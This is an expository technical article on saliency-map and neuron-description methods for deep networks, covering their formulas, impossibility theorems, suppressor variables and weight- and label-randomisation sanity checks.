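# The limits of neuron-level and input-attribution explanations of deep networks, and the sanity checks that test them

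## Two kinds of local explanation and what they claim

Deep neural networks learn tasks from examples, such as recognising objects in photographs, translating text or writing software. Training gradually adjusts the millions or billions of numbers that a network uses to produce its outputs. Nobody can tell from looking at those numbers why a network gave one output rather than another. Interpretability research tries to find out, and two of its most popular tools are local, meaning that each covers only a small piece of the whole. An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each part of one input, such as each pixel of a photograph, for how much it mattered to the output. A neuron description is an account, in words or a picture, of what makes one small component of the network active.

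People find both kinds of explanation easy to read, but this doesn't show that they are true of the network. Judging that requires knowing what the methods compute.

### The network as a function

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one for each colour value of each pixel, and passes it through a series of layers. Every layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, the biases. All layers but the last then apply a simple non-linear function $\phi$. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a network with $m$ layers is

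$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1} \phi(\dots \phi(W^1 x + b^1) \dots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and the biases $b$. The usual $\phi$ in image models is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A neuron is a single entry in a layer's output, and its activation is its value on a given input. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images when most of these methods appeared, apply the same small filter at every position, so each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel or feature map. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any single value like these that depends on the input. This includes neurons, channels and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned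 features.

The last layer outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit and written $S_c(x)$ for class $c$. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. Attribution methods usually explain the logit.

### Scoring the parts of an input

The simplest attribution map is the gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

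The gradient of a class score with respect to the input gives the rate at which the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified using it by analogy with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient supplies that function's weights. To draw the saliency map, they took the gradient's absolute value and kept the largest value among each pixel's three colour channels.

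Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if that input were set to zero. In a linear model, the product is exactly the pixel's term in the sum. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if zero represents black, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on the ball.

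Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for "nothing there", commonly a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, adds up the gradients on the way, and multiplies by the distance that each pixel has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

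Here $F$ is the output to be explained. The pixels' scores add up to exactly $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Other paths from baseline to input also give complete scores, but Sundararajan and colleagues argued from a list of axioms that the straight line is the natural choice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four repaired versions.

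SmoothGrad is an average. It adds random noise to the image, computes the map, repeats this $n$ times and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{1}^{n} M_c\left(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\right)$$

The result shows the score's average sensitivity across a small neighbourhood of the image. Smilkov and colleagues had noticed that the derivative for a single pixel can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person, and reasoned that a local average would be more meaningful than the value at any one point. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well in their trials, and using more than 50 samples hardly changed the resulting maps.

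Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient calculation itself. Computing a gradient means sending a signal backwards through the layers, and at each ReLU the ordinary rule lets the signal through only where the ReLU was active on the way forward. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a further condition, that the backward signal must itself be positive:

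$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}(x^{l} > 0) \cdot \mathbf{1}(R^{l+1} > 0) \cdot R^{l+1}$$

where $x^l$ is what enters the ReLU at layer $l$ and $R$ is the backward signal. What survives is a sharp picture of the parts of the image that push the chosen output up through active neurons. Springenberg and colleagues say plainly that this is no true gradient, only an "imputed version" of one.

GradCAM works at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each channel $A^k$, and use that average as the channel's weight:

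$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The map $L^c$ shows roughly where in the image the channels that favour the class are active. The final ReLU removes regions that count against the class, which probably belong to some other object. In the networks of the time, the map was a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which was enough to locate the cat but too coarse to show its stripes. To add this detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the grid and multiplied it by a Guided Backpropagation map, a combination they named Guided GradCAM.

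Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the output score as a quantity to hand back through the network. Each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, that is, activation $a_i$ times weight $w_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j} + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}\right)} R_j$$

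A pixel's score is the share of the output that finally reaches it. The small number $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that this rule reduces to gradient times input when the activation functions are piecewise linear (as ReLU is), the denominator includes the biases, and $\epsilon$ approaches zero. Two methods with quite different rationales can therefore produce the same map.

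Shapley-based scores come from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, measured from its output with none present, and let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the score of feature $i$ as

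$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr)$$

This is the average change in the output from adding feature $i$, taken over every order in which the features could be added. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations, which is impractical beyond about 20 features, so people use approximations, the best known being the SHAP family. The formula also doesn't define "absent". One can replace a missing feature with a baseline value, or average over values that are likely given the features still present, and these choices give different scores whenever features are correlated.

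### One function, two answers

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU to show how much the results of two of these definitions can differ. The network computes $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, and the input is $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays constant. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input.

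Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$, as completeness requires.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient shows that a small change to $x$ would not alter the output now. Integrated Gradients measures how much of the output's rise above the baseline came from $x$, which in this case is all of it. Readers misinterpret a heat map when they assume it shows one of these quantities and the software has computed the other.

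Complete methods can disagree too. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller value, while the Shapley calculation gives each input one half. They call preferring either result "somewhat subjective". Changing the baseline can also change the attributions. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey find that Integrated Gradients gives attributions of (1/2, 1/2) with the baseline (0, 0) but (0, 1) with the baseline (1, 0).

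### Describing a neuron

The easiest way to describe a neuron is to run many inputs through the network and look at those that activate it most. Springenberg and colleagues illustrated their filters with the ten image patches that activated each one most. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) had already presented a technique for projecting a feature map's activity back onto the image to show what had activated it.

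Feature visualisation dispenses with real images. Erhan and colleagues proposed in 2009 to generate an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, and Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to the class scores of an image classifier:

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

They hold the weights fixed, start with a blank image $I$ and adjust its pixels step by step to raise the score, while the second term keeps pixel values from growing without limit. They maximise the logit rather than the probability because a class's probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall. The method is inherently limited for neurons in higher layers because, as Springenberg and colleagues observe, these neurons respond to such varied inputs that no single image captures what activates them.

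Another approach matches neurons to concepts that people have already labelled. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) uses images with labels for individual pixels, marks the pixels where a neuron's activation is high, and measures their overlap with each concept. It calculates this overlap as intersection over union, which is the number of pixels where the neuron is highly active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

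Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example using whole images, in which a neuron is active on two dogs and a cat and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "pet" gets an overlap of 1, "dog" gets 0.67 and "animal" gets 0.5. But if human raters see only the images that activate the neuron, which Oikarinen and colleagues say is perhaps the most common way of checking descriptions, "animal" fits every image and scores as well as "pet", so top-activating examples alone cannot reveal that a description is too broad.

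For language models, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the whole process in 2023. A language model reads passages of text together with one neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word) and writes a short description of the neuron. A language model then receives only the description and new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token, a step called simulation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The test text mixes passages on which the neuron is most active with random passages. Bills and colleagues produced descriptions for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, but a later audit by Huang and colleagues cast doubt on many of them.

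### Plausible, faithful, and the use of a sanity check

An attribution map is a claim about how much each part of one input mattered to one output score. The claim does not extend to other inputs. A neuron description is a claim about one unit over all inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues hold that a good description identifies both the inputs that activate the unit and those that do not. Even a perfect description of this kind does not explain what the rest of the network does with the unit's activity.

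Either kind of explanation can seem plausible to a person without being faithful to the model. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier, studied by Ribeiro and colleagues, that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the snow, and a viewer who expected it to highlight the animal might think the map was poor. A map that clearly outlined the wolf would satisfy the viewer but hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

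Much of the early evidence for attribution methods concerned how plausible their maps looked. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that raw gradient maps might look speckled because the scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision. With no ground truth to compare against, they judged by eye whether the highlights fell on the object and whether the map for "monkey" marked the monkey and not the spoon beside it. On 200 random images, they found that SmoothGrad maps consistently looked more coherent than those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues had faced the same difficulty in evaluating maps, because when a map seems wrong, it is hard to tell whether the attribution method or the model is at fault.

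A sanity check can rule out an explanation method for a task even when the correct explanation is unknown. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave its output the same. If a change ought to matter for the task but the explanation stays the same, one can reject the method for that task. The paper gives the example of a network that reads CT scans. If the network is retrained on randomly shuffled diagnoses and the explanations don't change, they cannot have explained how scans relate to diagnoses. In the paper's experiments, Guided Backpropagation failed checks of this type, while the gradient and GradCAM passed.

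Passing a sanity check is much weaker evidence than failing one. Oikarinen and colleagues, who designed similar checks for the scores that people give to neuron descriptions, call passing necessary but not sufficient. A program that used a network's weights only to seed a random number generator would draw a different, meaningless map for every set of weights, and would pass any test of whether the map depends on the weights. Wang and colleagues warn that axioms have the same limit. For example, a rule that assigned the entire change in output to the top left pixel of every image would satisfy completeness.

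## What mathematics shows about attribution methods

Attribution methods are formulas, so we can prove some of their limits without experiments. But the proofs rest on assumptions, and a theorem about networks with random weights, or about the worst network in a large class, may not apply to a trained network.

### Backward passes that lose the class

Guided Backpropagation maps look much sharper than gradient maps, and they hardly change when the user picks a different class. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) traced both facts to the method's extra step of discarding negative backward signals.

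They began with a network that has one convolutional layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a final layer that outputs the class scores. All the weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so the network has learned nothing. Let $y^{(j)}$ be the $j$-th patch of the image, $w^{(i)}$ the $i$-th filter, and $V_{ij,k}$ the final-layer weight from filter $i$ at patch $j$ to class $k$. Up to scaling, the Guided Backpropagation signal that lands on patch $j$ is

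$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_{ij,k},\, 0)\;\, \mathbf{1}\left(w^{(i)} \cdot y^{(j)} > 0\right)\, w^{(i)}$$

The indicator keeps only the filters that the patch activates, which are those pointing at least slightly in the patch's direction. Their components in other directions are random and cancel out with enough filters, so their sum points along the patch. The weights $V$ don't disturb this, because the maximum makes them all non-negative and their average is the same for every class. Adding up the patches therefore gives approximately the input image for every class $k$.

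The gradient has no such maximum. Its $V$ values are as often negative as positive, so the sum averages out to zero and only noise remains, which is a reasonable map for an untrained network. DeconvNet, the projection technique of Zeiler and Fergus, keeps the maximum but drops the indicator, and it also produces noise in this network. If the network includes max-pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in each small region, DeconvNet reproduces the image too, because the largest activation is usually positive and pooling therefore has roughly the same effect as the indicator.

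The small size of convolutional filters matters because it leaves few directions to average over. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a network without local filters, even 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters did.

Nie and colleagues have only an approximate argument for trained networks, whose weights are not random. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so the maps recover only the parts of the image that contain those patterns. To explain why this partial image doesn't depend on the class, they compared the weights into two randomly picked neurons of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The two histograms were nearly the same, and they inferred that backpropagating from any neuron in that layer gives nearly the same picture.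 Two neurons are weak evidence for this, but their direct measurements are stronger. Over 10,000 photographs, the maps for two random classes were far more alike under Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet than under the gradient, in both trained and random networks. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly affected the Guided Backpropagation map.

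Other backward rules lose the class in a different way. Several methods related to layer-wise relevance propagation hand back positive contributions only, among them Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and the LRP variant known as $\alpha1\beta0$. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix that has no negative entries, and the finished map comes from the product of all these matrices. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that such a product approaches a matrix of rank 1 as the number of layers grows. A rank-1 matrix can be written $C = c\gamma^T$, so for any vector $v$

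$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^T v) = \lambda c$$

The result is always the same vector $c$ multiplied by some number $\lambda$, whatever relevance $v$ the upper layers pass down. Saliency maps are normalised, so $\lambda$ makes no visible difference.

An example with two neurons per layer shows how fast this happens. Suppose that at every layer neuron A passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30 per cent to the second, while neuron B passes 40 and 60 per cent. After one layer, it is easy to tell whether the relevance started at A or B. After four layers, relevance from A has split 57.5 to 42.5 and relevance from B 56.7 to 43.3, so if A and B stood for "cat" and "dog", the two maps would look the same.

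The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of layers and excludes some cases, such as matrices whose limit has orthogonal columns, which arise when a convolution processes each position separately, without mixing different parts of the image. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the effect in real networks. They replaced the relevance at the final layer with two random vectors, sent both back through the network, and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another standard image classifier, almost every modified backward rule reached at least 0.99. The effect doesn't require great depth, since the median for LRP-$\alpha1\beta0$ in a six-layer network was above 0.999999.

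Of the modified rules that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT didn't converge. It propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as they pass down through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the others. The basic LRP rule also keeps negative contributions and doesn't converge. One attempted fix uses the basic rule in the final dense layers and a positive-weighted rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, this lets the upper layers change how strongly a region is highlighted, but not which details appear within it.

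Whether it matters that a map ignores the network's upper layers depends on the use. Sixt and colleagues grant that such a map may be good enough for finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features predict the disease and a scan seldom contains evidence for a competing class. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that the earlier theories only describe known behaviour and predict nothing new. It proposes that these maps show the input information that the network used, rather than scores for the inputs. If that is right, the maps could help find a watermark that a classifier relies on, but they still couldn't explain why it chose "cat" over "dog".

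### Equal totals, opposite behaviour

Integrated Gradients and SHAP don't tamper with the backward pass, so neither result touches them. Their main attraction is completeness, but this fixes only the total of the scores, and two models with the same total can behave in opposite ways at the input. Take two functions of a single number:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le 1 \\ 4 - x & \text{if } x > 1 \end{cases}$$

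Both functions equal 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 2 at the input $x = 2$. Because there is only one input, every complete method must give it an attribution of 2 in both cases. But at $x = 2$, $f$ is rising and $g$ is falling, so someone who wanted a higher output should increase $x$ for $f$ and decrease it for $g$. The attribution doesn't show which change is needed because it is the same for both functions.

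Two functions that behave identically near the input can also get opposite scores. The function $h(x) = 4 - x$ equals $g$ everywhere above 1, but its value at the baseline is 4, so its attribution at $x = 2$ is $-2$. The scores differ because they also depend on what each function does along the rest of the path between the input and the baseline.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this trick is almost always available. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. For any behaviour of one feature near the input, and any score, a rich enough class of models contains a model that has this behaviour and gives the feature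 this score. A class is rich enough if it can continue the chosen behaviour with a couple of straight pieces further from the input, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input where the behaviour was chosen, as an all-black image normally does.

They then treat the user as someone running a statistical test. The user might want to know whether the output rises with a feature (the null hypothesis) or falls with it. Specificity is the chance of accepting the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the alternative is true, each taken for the least favourable model. For every test that relies on the attribution alone,

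$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin already achieves equality. The theorem shows that satisfying both requirements doesn't help to answer questions about what the model does near the input. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both.

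Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example from practice, a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. In general, a feature can have a strong effect even if its score is zero.

The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so attributions could still be right about nearly every network that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this possibility with an average-case result for the one-input models $ax^n - x$ at the point $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a Gaussian distribution. For a range of baselines, any complete and linear method gives a score with the opposite sign to the slope in between a quarter and a half of cases.

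Their second answer is an experiment in which they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For each of 20 test examples, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range to measure directly whether raising it increased the output and whether it mattered much at all. Then they tested whether the attributions could have predicted these results. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. On some of the tabular tasks, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input) did much better. On images, every method was close to chance.

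The tabular results are more informative than the image results, because Bilodeau and colleagues counted each pixel as a feature, and few people who look at a heat map want to know what would happen if one pixel became 10 per cent brighter. The networks were also small, even by the standards of 2022. Still, they were ordinary trained networks, and the failure appeared without anyone designing them to produce it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that linear feature attributions cannot model certain very simple functions in which one group of features is correlated, and it gives a positive result for methods that score whole groups of features.

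### A different neighbourhood for each method

The gradient distinguishes $f$ from $g$ at $x = 2$, where it is 1 for $f$ and $-1$ for $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether a feature matters for small enough changes. For large changes, it can be badly wrong. Extending the slope of $g$ from $x = 2$ down to $x = 0$ predicts an output of 4, but the actual output is 0. Integrated Gradients gets this large change in $g$ right but gets small changes near $x = 2$ wrong.

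Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that this is a general pattern. They proved that eight common methods all do the same thing, which is to fit a linear model to the network around the input. In their notation the explanation is

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

where $x_0$ is the input, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of linear models, $\xi$ is a random alteration of the input drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, and $\ell$ measures how badly the linear model $g$ fits the network $f$ on the altered input. The methods differ only in the alterations and in whether they match the network's outputs or its slopes.

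| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | input plus vanishingly small noise | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | input plus Gaussian noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | input plus Gaussian noise | outputs |
| Integrated Gradients (zero baseline) | input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Gradient times input | input scaled by a factor close to 1 | slopes |
| Occlusion | features switched off one at a time | outputs |
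| LIME, KernelSHAP | random sets of features switched off, weighted differently | outputs |

Guided Backpropagation, GradCAM and DeepLIFT don't fit this scheme.

A "no free lunch" theorem follows: however well an explanation fits the network in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, which measures how far the network is from the closest linear model. If the network is linear, that distance is zero and a single explanation can be right everywhere. Otherwise, looking for the best explanation makes sense only after choosing a neighbourhood.

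This theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists. The proof picks an input where the explanation fails and builds a neighbourhood that contains it, but such inputs might never occur in practice. The accompanying experiment is more worrying because it uses two neighbourhoods that researchers routinely choose. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 statistics about a country. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. A smaller change counted in the method's favour. When they set the features to zero, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP performed best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad performed best.

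Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

### Asking the model directly

Han and colleagues recommend choosing a neighbourhood first and then a method that suits it. They favour methods that add noise, such as SmoothGrad, for continuous data, and methods that switch features off for features that are either on or off. Sarpong and Commey ask only that anyone who publishes an attribution also report the assumptions behind it, such as the baseline and the definition of an absent feature, and they propose a ten-item checklist for this.

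Bilodeau and colleagues go further and suggest doing without the attribution. Once the user has stated a precise question, it is often possible to answer it by running the model. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance $\delta$, one can try $n$ random values in that range and see whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose the output cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of the feature. The test then never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with probability at least

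$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs of the model are enough for a probability of 92 per cent. But the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels that might hold a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is feasible for a small model, but a similar guarantee for a whole photograph would take too many runs to be practical. The guarantee also requires a known value of $L$, which is hard to obtain for a deep network. These are worst-case figures, and a model with more structure might need far fewer runs.

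### When an input matters to the model but not to the target

Running the model settles questions about the model. People often want an attribution to tell them about the world as well, for instance which symptoms go with a disease, and a very simple example shows how far apart the two can be. Let $y$ be the quantity to predict, either 1 or $-1$. One instrument measures it with some noise $n$, and a second instrument picks up only the noise:

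$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $y$ perfectly. Its weight on $x_2$ is $-1$, equal in size to its weight on $x_1$, although $x_2$ is statistically independent of $y$ and cannot predict $y$ on its own. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. If $y = 1$ and $n = 0.5$, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and $x_2$ a score of $-0.5$, which add up to the output of 1.

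Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked through a more general version in which the two inputs have correlated Gaussian noise. The best possible classifier is still linear, and the ratio of its weights is

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\, s_1}{s_2}$$

where $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the useless-looking input gets slightly more weight than the informative one, and other settings can more than double it. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and the usual forms of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score. So does pixel flipping, a popular test of whether attributions are faithful, because removing the suppressor makes the model's predictions worse.

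A few methods do give $x_2$ a score of zero. One of them, the linear activation pattern, scores an input by its covariance with the model's output. In the example above, the output is $y$, and $x_2$ doesn't vary with $y$, so its score is zero. Wilming and colleagues note that all the methods that succeed use correlations in the training data, while most of those that fail use only the model.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, last revised April 2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues consider it a serious fault for a method to give a non-zero score to an input that has no statistical association with the target. They hold that such a method is unfit for its usual purposes. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age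 may then reject a sound model, or look for a nonexistent link between age and the disease. Similarly, a high score for a protected attribute such as gender may only mean that the model is removing that attribute's influence from other inputs.

But the weight of $-1$ correctly describes the function. If the second instrument broke and always read 0, the output would become $y + n$, and the classifier would make mistakes whenever the noise was large enough to change the sign. A score of zero for $x_2$ would give an engineer no warning of this. Haufe and colleagues are right that changing the noise in the world would not change the output, since both instruments would pick up the change and it would cancel. But most attribution methods describe a different intervention, which changes only the number that reaches the model. So a non-zero score for a suppressor is faithful to the model, but it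 is a mistake to read it as evidence about $y$.

It is unclear how often this misleads people about deep networks. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors will rarely be perfectly independent of the target, and their proofs cover a linear model with two inputs. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods performed poorly, but it also used linear data. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting and weather could act as suppressors in photographs. For example, a classifier might use the snow around an animal only to correct for its glare on the fur. A faithful map would then highlight the snow, just as it would if the classifier used the snow to tell wolves from huskies.

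## Randomising the model's weights and the training labels

Each proof in the previous section depends on the formula of a particular method, but Adebayo and colleagues tested methods without analysing their formulas. For their parameter randomisation test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers. For their label randomisation test, they trained a second network on images with shuffled labels. Other researchers have since applied the same idea to the features that networks learn.

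### Replacing the trained weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so attribution maps can help someone debug it only if the maps change when the weights do. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether they do, using Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), and smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

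The cascading form of the test first gives random weights to the top layer, which outputs the class scores, then randomises the layer below as well, and continues downwards until no trained weights remain. Inception v3 consists of blocks that contain filters of several sizes, so the test randomises it block by block, in 17 stages. After each stage, the map for the same image is recomputed and compared with the original. The independent form randomises one layer at a time and leaves all the others trained, to show which layers a map depends on.

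They used several measures of similarity, because two maps can agree in one respect and differ in another. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. They calculated it both with signed scores and with absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counts for or against the class. The structural similarity index (SSIM) roughly measures how alike two images look by comparing their local means, variances and covariance. They also correlated the maps' histograms of gradients, which record the directions of edges in each small patch. To calibrate the measures, they compared the attribution maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every average was within 0.005 of zero.

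Gradient maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. This agrees with the proof by Nie and colleagues that Guided Backpropagation approximately recovers the input image. Guided GradCAM takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, so it fails in the same way. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised all the weights of a network trained to estimate a child's age in months from an X-ray. The new Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the original, so a radiologist could not have told from either map whether the network had been trained.

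They report that GradCAM maps changed too, but this result depends on the measure. On Inception v3, GradCAM's SSIM scores stayed among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed. This is possibly because GradCAM maps are smooth and coarse, and two smooth maps can score as similar even when they highlight different places. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows this clearly in an image model with a built-in attribution map. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, which would suggest a failure, but the rank correlation between image patches had become negative, and the overlap between the top tenth of patches had fallen to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

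With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The maps also remained similar to the originals by SSIM, the histogram measure and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps still marked the same pixels, but whether a pixel counted for or against the class had become arbitrary, a change that a viewer looking only at brightness would mostly have missed.

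### Shuffling the labels

The label test uses a network trained on randomised labels, rather than one with random weights, which has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that an image's label was unrelated to its content, and trained networks on the shuffled data until they reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images. The networks could do this only by memorising the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images.

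The gradient and SmoothGrad maps of the network trained on shuffled labels differed substantially from those of the network trained on true labels. GradCAM maps also changed and became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, which would look plausible to anyone who expected the digit to matter. In the Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps, many signs flipped, but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst might well mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

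The evidence from the label test is narrower than that from the weight test because it comes only from small networks and very simple images. MNIST digits also have a black background, which makes methods that multiply by the input look especially bad.

### Why the input shows through

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies it by an average of gradients. Randomising the network changes only the gradients. To isolate the effect of multiplying by the input, Adebayo and colleagues removed the network and multiplied an image by each of two unrelated random vectors. Both products looked like the image and like each other.

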